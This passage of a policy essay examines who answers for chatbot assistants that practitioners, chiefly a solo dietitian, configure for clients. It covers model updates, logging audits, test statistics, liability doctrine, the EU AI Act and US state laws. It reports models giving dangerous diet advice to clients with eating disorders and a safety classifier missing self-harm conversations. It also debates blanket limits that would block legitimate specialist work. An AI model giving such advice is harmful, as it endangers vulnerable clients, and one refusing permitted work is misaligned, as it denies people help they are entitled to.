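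The upgrade changed the platform, so the trial was a poor guide to the program people were using. Because the name stayed the same, users had no reason to suspect a change. NEDA had staff, a contract and a supplier it could call, but it learned of the problem from a member of the public. A dietitian working alone is less likely to discover such a problem before others do.

### What the practitioner can see

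OpenAI's rule that builders cannot read conversations with their GPTs protects clients, who may tell an assistant things they would not tell the dietitian. But it leaves her relying on clients to report problems, and a year without complaints is weak evidence of safety because a client may not recognise a harmful answer. She could ask clients to bring transcripts to appointments, though someone hiding an eating disorder is unlikely to bring the one that reveals it. She probably won't be able to read conversations with a plugin that contains only instructions and files either, because it runs in the client's own account and she has no server to record them.

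She can't keep an old model either, and OpenAI can replace it without her approval. She could detect a change herself by asking the same questions every week and comparing the answers, but clients might use the new model for several days before her next check.

The API gives developers much more control because they can request a dated version of a model, such as the GPT-5 release of 7 August 2025, and keep it until OpenAI shuts it down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Preview models may get only two weeks. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down that GPT-5 version on 11 December, which gave developers six months to compare it with its replacement.

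When a developer's software stores a conversation, it can also record the model version, system prompt and files in use at the time. A practitioner with these records can replay a bad conversation and change one thing at a time:

- If the answer is still harmful without the handouts, they are probably not the cause.
- If the bare model gives the same answer without her instructions, the error probably comes from the base model, though a better prompt might still prevent it.
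- If the old model answers safely and the new one doesn't, the switch is the likely cause.

She would need to run each comparison several times, because a model's responses to the same message can vary. With a custom GPT, she could remove a file or try the question in ordinary ChatGPT, but she couldn't bring back a retired model.

Logs can also reveal failures that nobody has reported. Stamatis and colleagues checked 20,000 real conversations with Ash, using an AI judge to select possible cases for clinicians to review. The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, though the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Someone who builds a custom GPT could not carry out this audit. Such an audit also lets strangers read people's most private messages, so a practitioner must settle questions of confidentiality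 before she stores anything.

Few dietitians would set up such a system themselves, and OpenAI is withdrawing some of the tools that might have helped. It scheduled its stored prompts and its testing platform, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and told developers to keep prompts in their own code and move their tests to another product. In practice, a solo practitioner depends on her reseller. She can ask whether it saves conversations, keeps the model version fixed and records every change to her prompt.

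### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the dietitian sends her assistant 50 risky messages and gets 50 safe replies. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be about 6%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure, gives nearly the same answer.

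If each of her 60 clients has two risky conversations a year, the assistant will handle 120 of them. At a failure rate of 5.8%, it would fail in about seven. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

| Clean independent trials | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 120 risky conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.0 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
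| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

A single failure among the first 50 trials would raise the limit to about 9%. To lower it to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours of work at two minutes each. Software could send the messages, as it did when Rodriguez and colleagues tested the GPT Store, but judging the replies is harder. The AI judge in *DelusionEval* was 77.9% accurate against human labels. A judge with that accuracy could mislabel several hundred of 3,000 replies, so she would have to read many of them herself.

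Only trials that involve risk should count towards the total. Clinicians working with Stamatis and colleagues reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources when it should have. The researchers correctly gave 0.5% as the upper limit on the failure rate across all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. By the same method as in the table, six conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in conversations of this kind.

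A larger problem is that the test questions may not be independent. Fifty rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 50. If the dietitian writes ten versions of each of five situations, and the result depends almost entirely on the situation, she has in effect run five trials, which raises her upper limit from 6% to 45%.

Failures in use may cluster too. Most of the 120 risky conversations might come from four or five unwell clients, some of whom have long chats where each reply builds on the last. A 5% failure rate could then mean six scattered mistakes, or one client who gets dangerous advice every week for six weeks. The repeated advice would probably do more harm, and 50 short tests, each started in a new chat, would be unlikely to reveal it.

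Her count of clean trials also goes back to zero whenever the platform replaces the model.

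## How much skill a lab should assume in the person who configures an assistant

Showing that an assistant rarely fails can take thousands of test conversations, and few practitioners who work alone will run that many. The labs' terms still leave the practitioner responsible for much of what her assistant does. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a lab can expect her to know and do.

### Field knowledge, configuration skill and monitoring capacity

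The dietitian needs knowledge of her field to recognise that an 800-calorie plan could harm someone with an eating disorder. She needs configuration skill to turn that knowledge into instructions the model follows, and to test whether it does. To monitor the assistant, she needs access to the conversations, time to read them and a way to reach a client quickly.

People who configure assistants often have technical skill, clinical knowledge or the ability to monitor conversations without having the other two. A programmer might build a reliable minimum calorie limit but set it at the wrong number. A dietitian might know the right number but never write it down, because in a consultation she would notice that something was wrong. The ability to monitor also depends on the product, since even a skilled builder cannot see clients' conversations with a custom GPT.

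A professional licence is evidence only that its holder knows the field. Anthropic relies on much the same evidence for the "qualified person" who must review high-risk recommendations. That works reasonably well when the professional reads each recommendation before the client does, because she can catch a bad plan without knowing why the model wrote it. When the assistant answers clients directly, nobody reviews its recommendations first, so her skill in configuring the assistant and her capacity to monitor it matter much more.

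### How non-experts write and test prompts

The best-known study of non-experts, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked ten people with little or no experience of prompting to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The participants wrote instructions as they would for a person and were reluctant to include example conversations. They also tested haphazardly, and many stopped once an instruction had worked in one conversation or gave up on an approach after it had failed once.

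The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which often failed to follow plain instructions. Current models follow them far better, so the advice about wording is dated. The findings about testing habits are probably less dated, because those habits come from the people rather than the model.

Later studies point to a different difficulty, which is knowing what to ask for. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 novices either to practise stating complete requirements for a chatbot or to take a conventional course in prompting techniques. Scores rose by 20% in the first group and 1% in the second. Software that automatically improves prompts could not close the gap because it could not supply requirements the novice had left out.

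This fits the dietitian's prompt, which is clearly worded but missing one sentence. It is also mildly encouraging, because stating requirements is closer to her professional training than programming is. But the trial was small, with 30 people, and the participants were not practitioners writing for their own clients.

In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models met 41.1% of requirements that the prompt had not mentioned. However, prompts that left requirements out were about twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed. An assistant that asks about eating disorders without being told to may therefore stop asking after the platform replaces the model, and the practitioner may never have known that she was relying on it to ask.

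People also struggle to improve a prompt when nobody tells them which answers are right. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people repeatedly revised prompts for sorting data into categories, without an answer key. After at least four rounds, only nine had improved the model's accuracy. The dietitian has an advantage because she can judge a meal plan herself, but she loses it if she cannot see the plans once the assistant is in use.

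A practitioner's expertise can mislead her when she tests an assistant. She knows that vomiting and a missed period are relevant, so she mentions them, while a client may write only that they feel bloated and want to eat less. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap of this kind. Given complete written medical scenarios, models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When 1,298 members of the public described the same scenarios to the models in their own words, participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models are old and the task was diagnosis, so the figures don't carry over to a meal planner. Still, a practitioner would learn more from testing the assistant with a few clients' questions than with many of her own.

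None of these studies followed licensed practitioners who built assistants for their own clients, but they suggest that a lab should expect an intelligent, careful professional to leave out important requirements and stop testing too early.

### When a supplier may rely on the person in the middle

US product liability law has two rules for when a supplier whose product reaches the public through someone more knowledgeable may leave warnings to that person. Courts developed them for drugs, chemicals and machinery, and it is unsettled whether they would apply either rule to an AI model. The conditions are still useful because they set out when it is fair to rely on an intermediary.

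#### The learned-intermediary rule

A drug maker can normally meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the drug's risks against it and decides whether to prescribe the drug. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of US law that courts often follow, limits the rule to health professionals who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the maker knows or has reason to know that the professionals are not in that position, it must warn the patient.

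Some courts have made such exceptions, requiring makers to warn patients directly about vaccines given in mass programmes, where no doctor assessed each person. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court did the same for a contraceptive implant that the maker had advertised to consumers, although most states have not followed that ruling.

Like the doctor, the dietitian knows her clients better than the lab does, can take a history, and decides who gets the link. But the doctor has a label that lists side effects, often with their rates in trials, and the tablets don't change after the first prescription. The dietitian has no figure for how often the model gives dangerous advice to someone with an eating disorder, and the platform can replace the model without asking her. She also doesn't control access, because her clients can use ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets directly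 to them.

The rule as written covers only health professionals, so it excludes coaches, tutors and lawyers but might apply to a dietitian or therapist. Even then, the lab would have to show that it had adequately warned the professional, and a general statement that AI can make mistakes is little warning about eating disorders.

#### The sophisticated-intermediary rule

This rule extends to buyers outside medicine. California's Supreme Court set out its conditions in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or know that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the product's users. A court decides whether that reliance is reasonable by considering how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could practically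 have warned users itself.

The case concerned a company that brokered sales of crocidolite, an especially dangerous type of asbestos, to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the evidence did not show that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was. The court held that the trial judge should not have overturned the jury's verdict against the broker.

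The dietitian is in a similar position. She knows the danger of severe food restriction very well, but that doesn't establish that she knows how badly models can handle it. She probably does not know that models have handled eating disorders worse than suicide in tests, or that one update to a newer model coincided with a threefold rise in harmful replies.

The last factor also weighs against the lab. An asbestos broker could not easily warn a factory's workers, but a lab could warn the client through its model during the conversation.

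The lab's best reply is that the practitioner could have found out about the failures by reading the research or testing the assistant. That is somewhat reasonable to expect of a reseller with engineers and thousands of customers. It is a lot to expect of someone with 60 clients, especially as the lab can measure the failures much more easily. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company. In one evaluation of ChatGPT working with patient records, they rated responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, which leaves about 39 that were not "safe". A hospital can plan around a rate like that. But the evaluation covered tasks such as medication reviews for clinicians, so the dietitian can't apply that rate to a client using a meal planner alone.

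A solo practitioner who cannot see the model's failure rates therefore does not comfortably meet the conditions of either rule. She would come much closer if the lab published each model's failure rates on the dangers of her field, told her before the model changed, and gave her some way to find out about bad answers.

### What the labs offer, and who can get it

Labs already verify some customers, mostly to decide who may have fewer safeguards. Customers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards in areas where its real-time filters might block legitimate work. Under Anthropic's usage policy, eligibility depends on each programme's criteria. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders, with separate approval for its specialised models.

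These programmes guard against skilled customers with bad intentions. The dietitian means well, and a filter for dangerous biology would seldom interfere with meal planning. Neither lab's programme checks whether a well-meaning person has the skill to configure an assistant for vulnerable clients.

OpenAI's healthcare products are more relevant, but a dietitian in solo practice can get only some of them.

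| Offer | Who can get it | A dietitian in solo practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber and life sciences programmes | Applicants who meet each programme's criteria | Little reason to apply |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, as of June 2026 | Not eligible on that list |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Healthcare organisations, through OpenAI's sales team or Amazon's cloud marketplace | Unlikely |
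| Healthcare model configurations | Organisations with API access | Yes, if she or a developer can build the software |
| Teen safety policies | Anyone | Yes, with the same technical help |

#### Products for clinicians

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a help page, describes a free version of ChatGPT with cited medical search. Clinicians need a US National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies health providers in billing, and a licence that an outside company can verify, so a family doctor who works alone can get it. In June 2026, dietitians, psychologists, counsellors and all clinicians outside the United States were ineligible. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, still described it in November as free for eligible US clinicians.

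OpenAI verifies a licence for the product, which mainly helps clinicians with their own work, such as drafting patient instructions. A professional will usually read its answers before a client does. Members could also build custom GPTs, but OpenAI had no separate check on their skill in configuring them. Anyone, licensed or not, could build a health GPT and send clients the link.

A small practice is even less likely to get ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* says that the price depends on the organisation's size and needs, and directs buyers to the sales team. An administrator controls who may use which tools. Individual clinicians' accounts cannot connect to Epic, a widely used patient-record system, so a solo doctor has less information to work with than one in a hospital.

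#### Healthcare configurations in the API

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI began offering versions of its models adapted for healthcare through the API. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, the models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Customers do not need a ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace, and the announcement mentions no licence check. A wellness coach could presumably use the models on the same terms as a doctor.

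This gives the assistant better information about nutrition, a subject a dietitian already knows. Better evidence about very low-calorie diets might make its advice to the client in the running example more cautious. But the assistant would still have no information about the client's eating disorder, and someone would still have to write the missing instruction and read the transcripts.

The API also has tools that could help with monitoring. Since June 2026, developers have been able to request moderation scores with each reply, covering both the client's message and the reply. A dashboard shows which requests OpenAI has blocked, grouped by a code that the developer assigns to each user. A practitioner could use the dashboard to spot a client who repeatedly triggers blocks, but not one who makes polite, risky requests that trigger none.

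#### Health data leaves her with more of the monitoring

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires many healthcare providers to sign an agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data for them. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) sets terms for customers who sign this agreement for the API or for the standard versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. It excludes consumer plans and ChatGPT Business. It also bars customers from creating accounts for patients directly on OpenAI's services, so a practitioner who wants patients to use an assistant has to put it in her own application.

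Under these terms, the customer has to set up her own monitoring of how people use the service. In the API, OpenAI stops logging conversations for abuse monitoring and human review. It may still screen them automatically and keep the results, such as dates, counts and confidence scores, but not the content. This is good for patients who don't want strangers to read about their illness, but a practice with one dietitian has to do more of the monitoring itself when the conversations are most sensitive.

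#### Policies for teenagers

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of free safety policies, written as prompts for a model that checks content. They cover harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous challenges, and romantic or violent role-play. Anyone can download them, including a tutor who works alone, but someone has to connect the checking model to the assistant so that it examines each message. A tutor who has only filled in the fields of a custom GPT cannot do that.

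In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that "even experienced teams often struggle" to turn safety goals into precise rules, because this takes both subject expertise and deep AI knowledge. It also called developers "best positioned" to understand the risks of their own products. These statements are compatible, since a tutor may understand the risks to her pupils without being able to write a rule that covers them. But the first statement makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it can safely leave the rule-writing to her.

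### Four policies a lab could adopt

A lab that assumes every practitioner is an expert would set few fixed limits on how they configure an assistant. Competent small practices would gain most, because they could build what their clients need without asking permission. Some rural and low-income clients would also gain, if an assistant is the only help they can get between rare appointments. But a bad assistant would hurt these clients most, since they may have no other professional who would notice the problem. The policy also relies on practitioners knowing how to configure an assistant well, and the prompting studies suggest many people don't.

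If the lab assumes that a layperson will configure the assistant, it would set cautious limits that no practitioner could remove. These limits would protect clients with an undisclosed illness. But some patients need a very low-calorie diet under supervision, and an eating-disorder specialist may want the assistant to discuss bingeing frankly. These patients and specialists would lose a useful tool because other practitioners might misuse it. The loss would fall mainly on clients who cannot afford frequent appointments, since those who can would get the same help in person.

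Refusing does not stop people from getting health advice from AI. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare.

A lab could verify professional licences. This would exclude people who falsely call themselves dietitians, and licensed practitioners have careers to lose. But the check would favour professions on the lab's list. It would shut out coaches and most private tutors, who have no licence to show, and even competent dietitians if the lab never added their profession. Clients who rely on community health workers or peer supporters, as many do where clinicians are scarce, would also lose their assistants. The dietitian with the missing sentence would still pass the check, and a "verified" badge might make her clients trust the 800-calorie plan more.

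A lab could allow almost anything in low-risk uses and add requirements as the possible harm grows. Photon, one of OpenAI's healthcare plugins, is an existing example. It can help draft a prescription, but a clinician must verify their identity to sign and send one, and must review each prescription individually. It doesn't support controlled substances. Such a policy would hardly affect most tutors and coaches, and would give clients at high risk more protection.

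This policy could disadvantage small practices, because they would spread its fixed workload over fewer clients. Suppose a lab requires 20 hours of documented testing for a high-risk assistant. That is 20 minutes per client for a dietitian with 60 clients, but 12 seconds per client for a company with 6,000. If the dietitian decides not to offer an assistant, her clients may have to use the company's or go without. Rural clients are especially likely to face this choice, because their only local dietitian probably has a small practice.

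A lab that classifies assistants by their descriptions would also rate a meal planner as low-risk, alongside recipe apps, but the danger in the running example comes from the combination of this client and this request.

Varying latitude with risk is still the best of the four approaches, if the lab measures risk during the conversation as well as when the practitioner builds the assistant. Any assistant, whatever its label, would then ask questions before responding to a request for 800 calories a day. A practitioner could turn off these questions by setting each client's target herself, so the assistant's latitude would depend on what she does for the client rather than on her title.

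Within that policy, a lab should assume that even a verified doctor is no better than a layperson at configuring an assistant. A required question about risky requests could expose a gap like the dietitian's in about a minute, and it would also improve store review. The question resembles the training that helped the novices in the study by Ma and colleagues, and the only burden on an expert is the minute it takes.

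The lab could also remove much of the fixed cost by writing one set of test conversations for diet assistants and running it on all of them whenever the model changes. 300 requests would cost less than a dollar per assistant at the price Rodriguez and colleagues paid for their automated tests of the GPT Store. Judging the replies reliably would cost more, because dietitians would have to check the AI judge's work, but thousands of practices could share that expense.

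## Which statutes reach the practitioner, the platform and the lab

A lab can decide how much skill to assume in the people who configure its models, unless a legislature decides for it. The European Union sets out the duties of each party in the chain in a single law, the AI Act. The United States has no equivalent, so a practitioner there has to check state laws on therapy and chatbots, licensing rules and federal law on medical devices.

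### Roles under the EU AI Act

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* quotes the definition of a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, according to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. Labs have separate duties as providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and giving information to businesses that build on it. Providers outside the EU must comply if they offer their products there, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

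OpenAI is therefore the provider of both its models and ChatGPT. The dietitian is at least a deployer, because she uses ChatGPT in her work. Her client is neither, since planning one's own dinners is a personal activity.

The dietitian may also be a provider. If she pays a developer to build a meal planner through the API and gives it to clients under her practice's name, she fits the definition closely. The case is weaker for a custom GPT, which runs inside ChatGPT under OpenAI's brand, although she chose its name and wrote its instructions. Being the provider of an ordinary meal planner adds little beyond some transparency duties, but the provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk takes on far more duties than one person could easily handle.

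### When a practitioner takes over the provider's duties

Article 25 makes someone else the provider of a high-risk system in three situations, set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*:

- They put their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
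- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The naming rule covers only systems that are already high-risk, so the dietitian can put her logo on an ordinary meal planner without triggering Article 25. The rule about changing a system's purpose is a greater concern for practitioners, because most of them start with a general-purpose chatbot.

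A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit, but not diet advice, coaching or psychotherapy. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that a purpose outside the list cannot make a system high-risk by this route. A therapist could still deploy a listed system unintentionally, because the list also covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data. These could include an assistant that judges a client's mood from their voice, but not one that reads only typed messages.

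The other route is product safety law, which for these practitioners mainly means the rules on medical devices. If a therapist configures a general chatbot to treat depression, she may turn it into a medical device and then a high-risk AI system.

A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider tells people about it. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission takes the view that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A therapist who writes "not a medical device" at the bottom of a page headed "Treat your depression between sessions" would gain little from the disclaimer. Having a person check the output does not change the classification either, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The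 draft guidelines are not binding, and when the Commission published them it was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

#### What the lab owes the new provider

When a practitioner takes over as provider, the original provider must help her comply. The EU strengthened this duty in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original provider must supply technical documentation, give access for testing and tell her about "known limitations and failure modes", which a solo practitioner has little other way to learn about.

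However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A lab that forbids this change therefore doesn't have to help a therapist who makes it. This is reasonable when the lab actually discourages such uses, but a lab could also forbid them mainly to avoid the work.

The exception applies only to that paragraph of Article 25. Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A therapist who builds through the API could rely on this, but the supplier has little reason to write a special contract for one practice. The Omnibus made breaches of either paragraph punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

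### Configuring is not retraining

A practitioner could also, in theory, become the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission published guidelines on this in July 2025, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, summarises as covering both modification and further training. As a rule of thumb, someone becomes the provider of a model by modifying it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

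Writing a system prompt and uploading handouts involve no training, so they can never cross this threshold. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model with extra examples, is very unlikely to cross it either. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token, or fragment of text. Suppose a dietitian fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on one million tokens of her own advice:

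6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁶ tokens = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. She would be using less than one five-millionth of that amount.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between companies that fine-tune models, those that integrate them into products and those that deploy them. The threshold determines only who is responsible for the model. A therapist who never retrains a model can still become the provider of a high-risk system, because one sentence in her prompt or on her website can change the system's purpose.

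### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The dates below follow the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Applies from | Rules | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices; AI literacy | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Labs |
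| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Mainly providers of chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | Providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems on the Annex III list, and Article 25 for them | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products, and Article 25 for them | Providers and deployers |

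Article 25 therefore doesn't bind anyone yet. Even after 2028, a therapist whose assistant was already in use would come under the high-risk rules only if its design changed significantly. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether switching to a new model counts as such a change. If switching does count, the platform could bring her under those rules by changing the model without asking her.

The transparency rules do apply now. A chatbot's provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. ChatGPT's own interface probably gives this notice for a custom GPT. If the dietitian has her own branded app, she may have to add it herself. The app's provider must also ensure that generated text carries a machine-readable mark, which a small practice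 can hardly build alone. According to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, the Commission encourages labs to put such marks into their models so that businesses that build on them can comply.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed the use of its guidance on these duties until the Commission had formally adopted every language version, but it did not postpone the duties themselves.

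The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The meal planner probably doesn't do this, because it answers an 800-calorie request without exploiting the illness behind it. A coach who told an assistant to frighten isolated clients into buying more sessions would be much more likely to violate the ban.

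#### The literacy duty misses people who work alone

Article 4 is the closest the EU AI Act comes to requiring skill from the person who configures an assistant. Since July 2026, it has required providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Before that, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The EU relaxed the duty partly because it burdened small businesses.

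Read literally, Article 4 requires more of a clinic with three receptionists than of a dietitian who works alone. She has no staff to train, and the article doesn't require her to learn anything about AI herself, even though she is the only person who configures and tests the assistant.

#### Two regulators and a small fine

The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. It would therefore handle a complaint about OpenAI's part in a custom GPT, and a national authority would handle one about the dietitian's part. If the national authority suspects OpenAI, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the dietitian builds her own app on OpenAI's model, the national authority would normally supervise the app and the Commission the model. Neither regulator would necessarily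 examine the whole chain.

The Act caps fines for small businesses at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. A dietitian with a turnover of €80,000 could pay at most €2,400 for breaking the transparency rules (3%) and €5,600 for a banned practice (7%). If she became a high-risk provider, her main burden would be the documentation, testing and conformity assessment. The Omnibus lets small firms use a simplified documentation form and a lighter quality-management system, but they still have to meet the requirements.

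### Illinois targets the licensed therapist

Illinois has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, is short and restricts professionals directly.

Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. This binds companies as well as individuals. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks, such as keeping records. She stays fully responsible for everything the AI produces. She may not let it:

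- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that she hasn't reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The law defines therapeutic communication broadly. It includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, if this is done in a professional setting to address a mental health concern. It is therefore illegal for a therapist's AI assistant to talk clients through a panic attack, even if the therapist wrote excellent instructions and every client agreed. The law provides for written consent only when the therapist uses AI in connection with recorded or transcribed sessions, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

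The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If the state counted each of a therapist's 60 clients as a separate violation, the maximum would be $600,000, although the state must consider the degree of harm.

In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, models answered deluded clients more safely when they first looked for delusional beliefs, but the ban on detecting mental states means an Illinois therapist could not legally add that step. Even a scheduling assistant might have to recognise that a client is suicidal before it can give a crisis number, and the Act has no exception for emergencies. The state would be unlikely to punish a therapist for a crisis referral, but she has to rely on its discretion.

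Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Ordinary ChatGPT probably remains available to clients, either because of the self-help exemption or because OpenAI does not offer it as therapy. Clients can therefore lose an assistant that has their therapist's safeguards and turn to one that doesn't. The best argument for the law is that clients may trust an assistant more when it comes from their therapist, and that a ban is much easier to enforce than a standard for good prompts. Given how poorly therapy bots did in the 2025 tests, the ban was a defensible precaution. It will be harder to justify if assistants configured by professionals prove safer than the general chatbots their clients would otherwise use.

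The Act lists psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other professions, but not dietitians. Meal planning for healthy adults isn't therapy, so the Act shouldn't affect it. But under the Act, therapy includes any service to treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. If the dietitian advertised her assistant as help with recovery from binge eating, the state could argue that she was offering therapy without a licence that the Act recognises.

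### Other state laws

Nevada and Utah also passed laws on AI and mental health in 2025. California added laws on companion chatbots and on AI that implies it has a health licence, both in force since January 2026.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule | Penalty | Licensed professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Therapists and anyone who offers therapy | No AI in therapeutic communication with clients | Up to $10,000 per violation | A direct target |
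| Nevada, AB 406 | AI companies and mental health professionals | No AI offered as mental healthcare; no AI in direct care | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; discipline for professionals | A direct target, except for administrative tasks |
| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclose that it is AI; limits on advertising and on selling users' data | Up to $2,500 per violation | Not exempt as such |
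| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure, a suicide protocol and extra protection for minors | Damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Not exempt |
| California, AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | No implying that a licensed person gives the AI's health advice | Action by licensing boards | Not exempt |

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how suppliers run them. A supplier can strengthen its legal defence by adopting and filing a written safety policy, with licensed therapists involved in developing the chatbot. A therapist's expertise can therefore support a legal defence in Utah, but not in Illinois or Nevada.

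California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots that a business uses only for customer service. A coach's assistant that remembers a client's divorce and asks about it each week might be covered, while a meal planner that starts every chat afresh is unlikely to be. If a chatbot is covered, its operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and publish it on its website. The law defines the operator as whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users. That fits OpenAI or a reseller better than a coach, but a coach with her own app could also be an operator. Users can sue under this law without waiting for a regulator.

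AB 489 affects many more practitioners. It extends California's bans on false professional titles to the advertising and replies of AI systems. The dietitian may tell clients that she is a registered dietitian, but if her assistant introduces itself as one, she has a problem under state law as well as the labs' usage policies. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so an assistant that opens every chat with "As a registered dietitian" could produce hundreds of violations a month.

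California's AB 3030 requires clinics, doctors' offices and group practices to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has reviewed are exempt. The law doesn't list solo therapists' or dietitians' offices, so it may not cover the smallest practices, even though the rule would suit them well.

State legislatures considered more chatbot bills in 2026, so a practitioner should check the current law both where she works and wherever her clients live.

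#### Unlicensed practice

Even in states with no AI statute, older licensing laws generally prohibit people without a licence from practising medicine, psychology or law. A life coach whose AI assistant diagnoses a client with depression can break such a law without personally making the diagnosis.

A practitioner's licence allows her to do more, but usually only in the states that granted it. If a client forwards the link to a cousin in another state, the assistant may give individual advice where she has no right to practise. It is uncertain whether a licensing board would treat that advice as hers. She would have a better defence if she had restricted the assistant to her own clients.

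### When an assistant becomes a medical device

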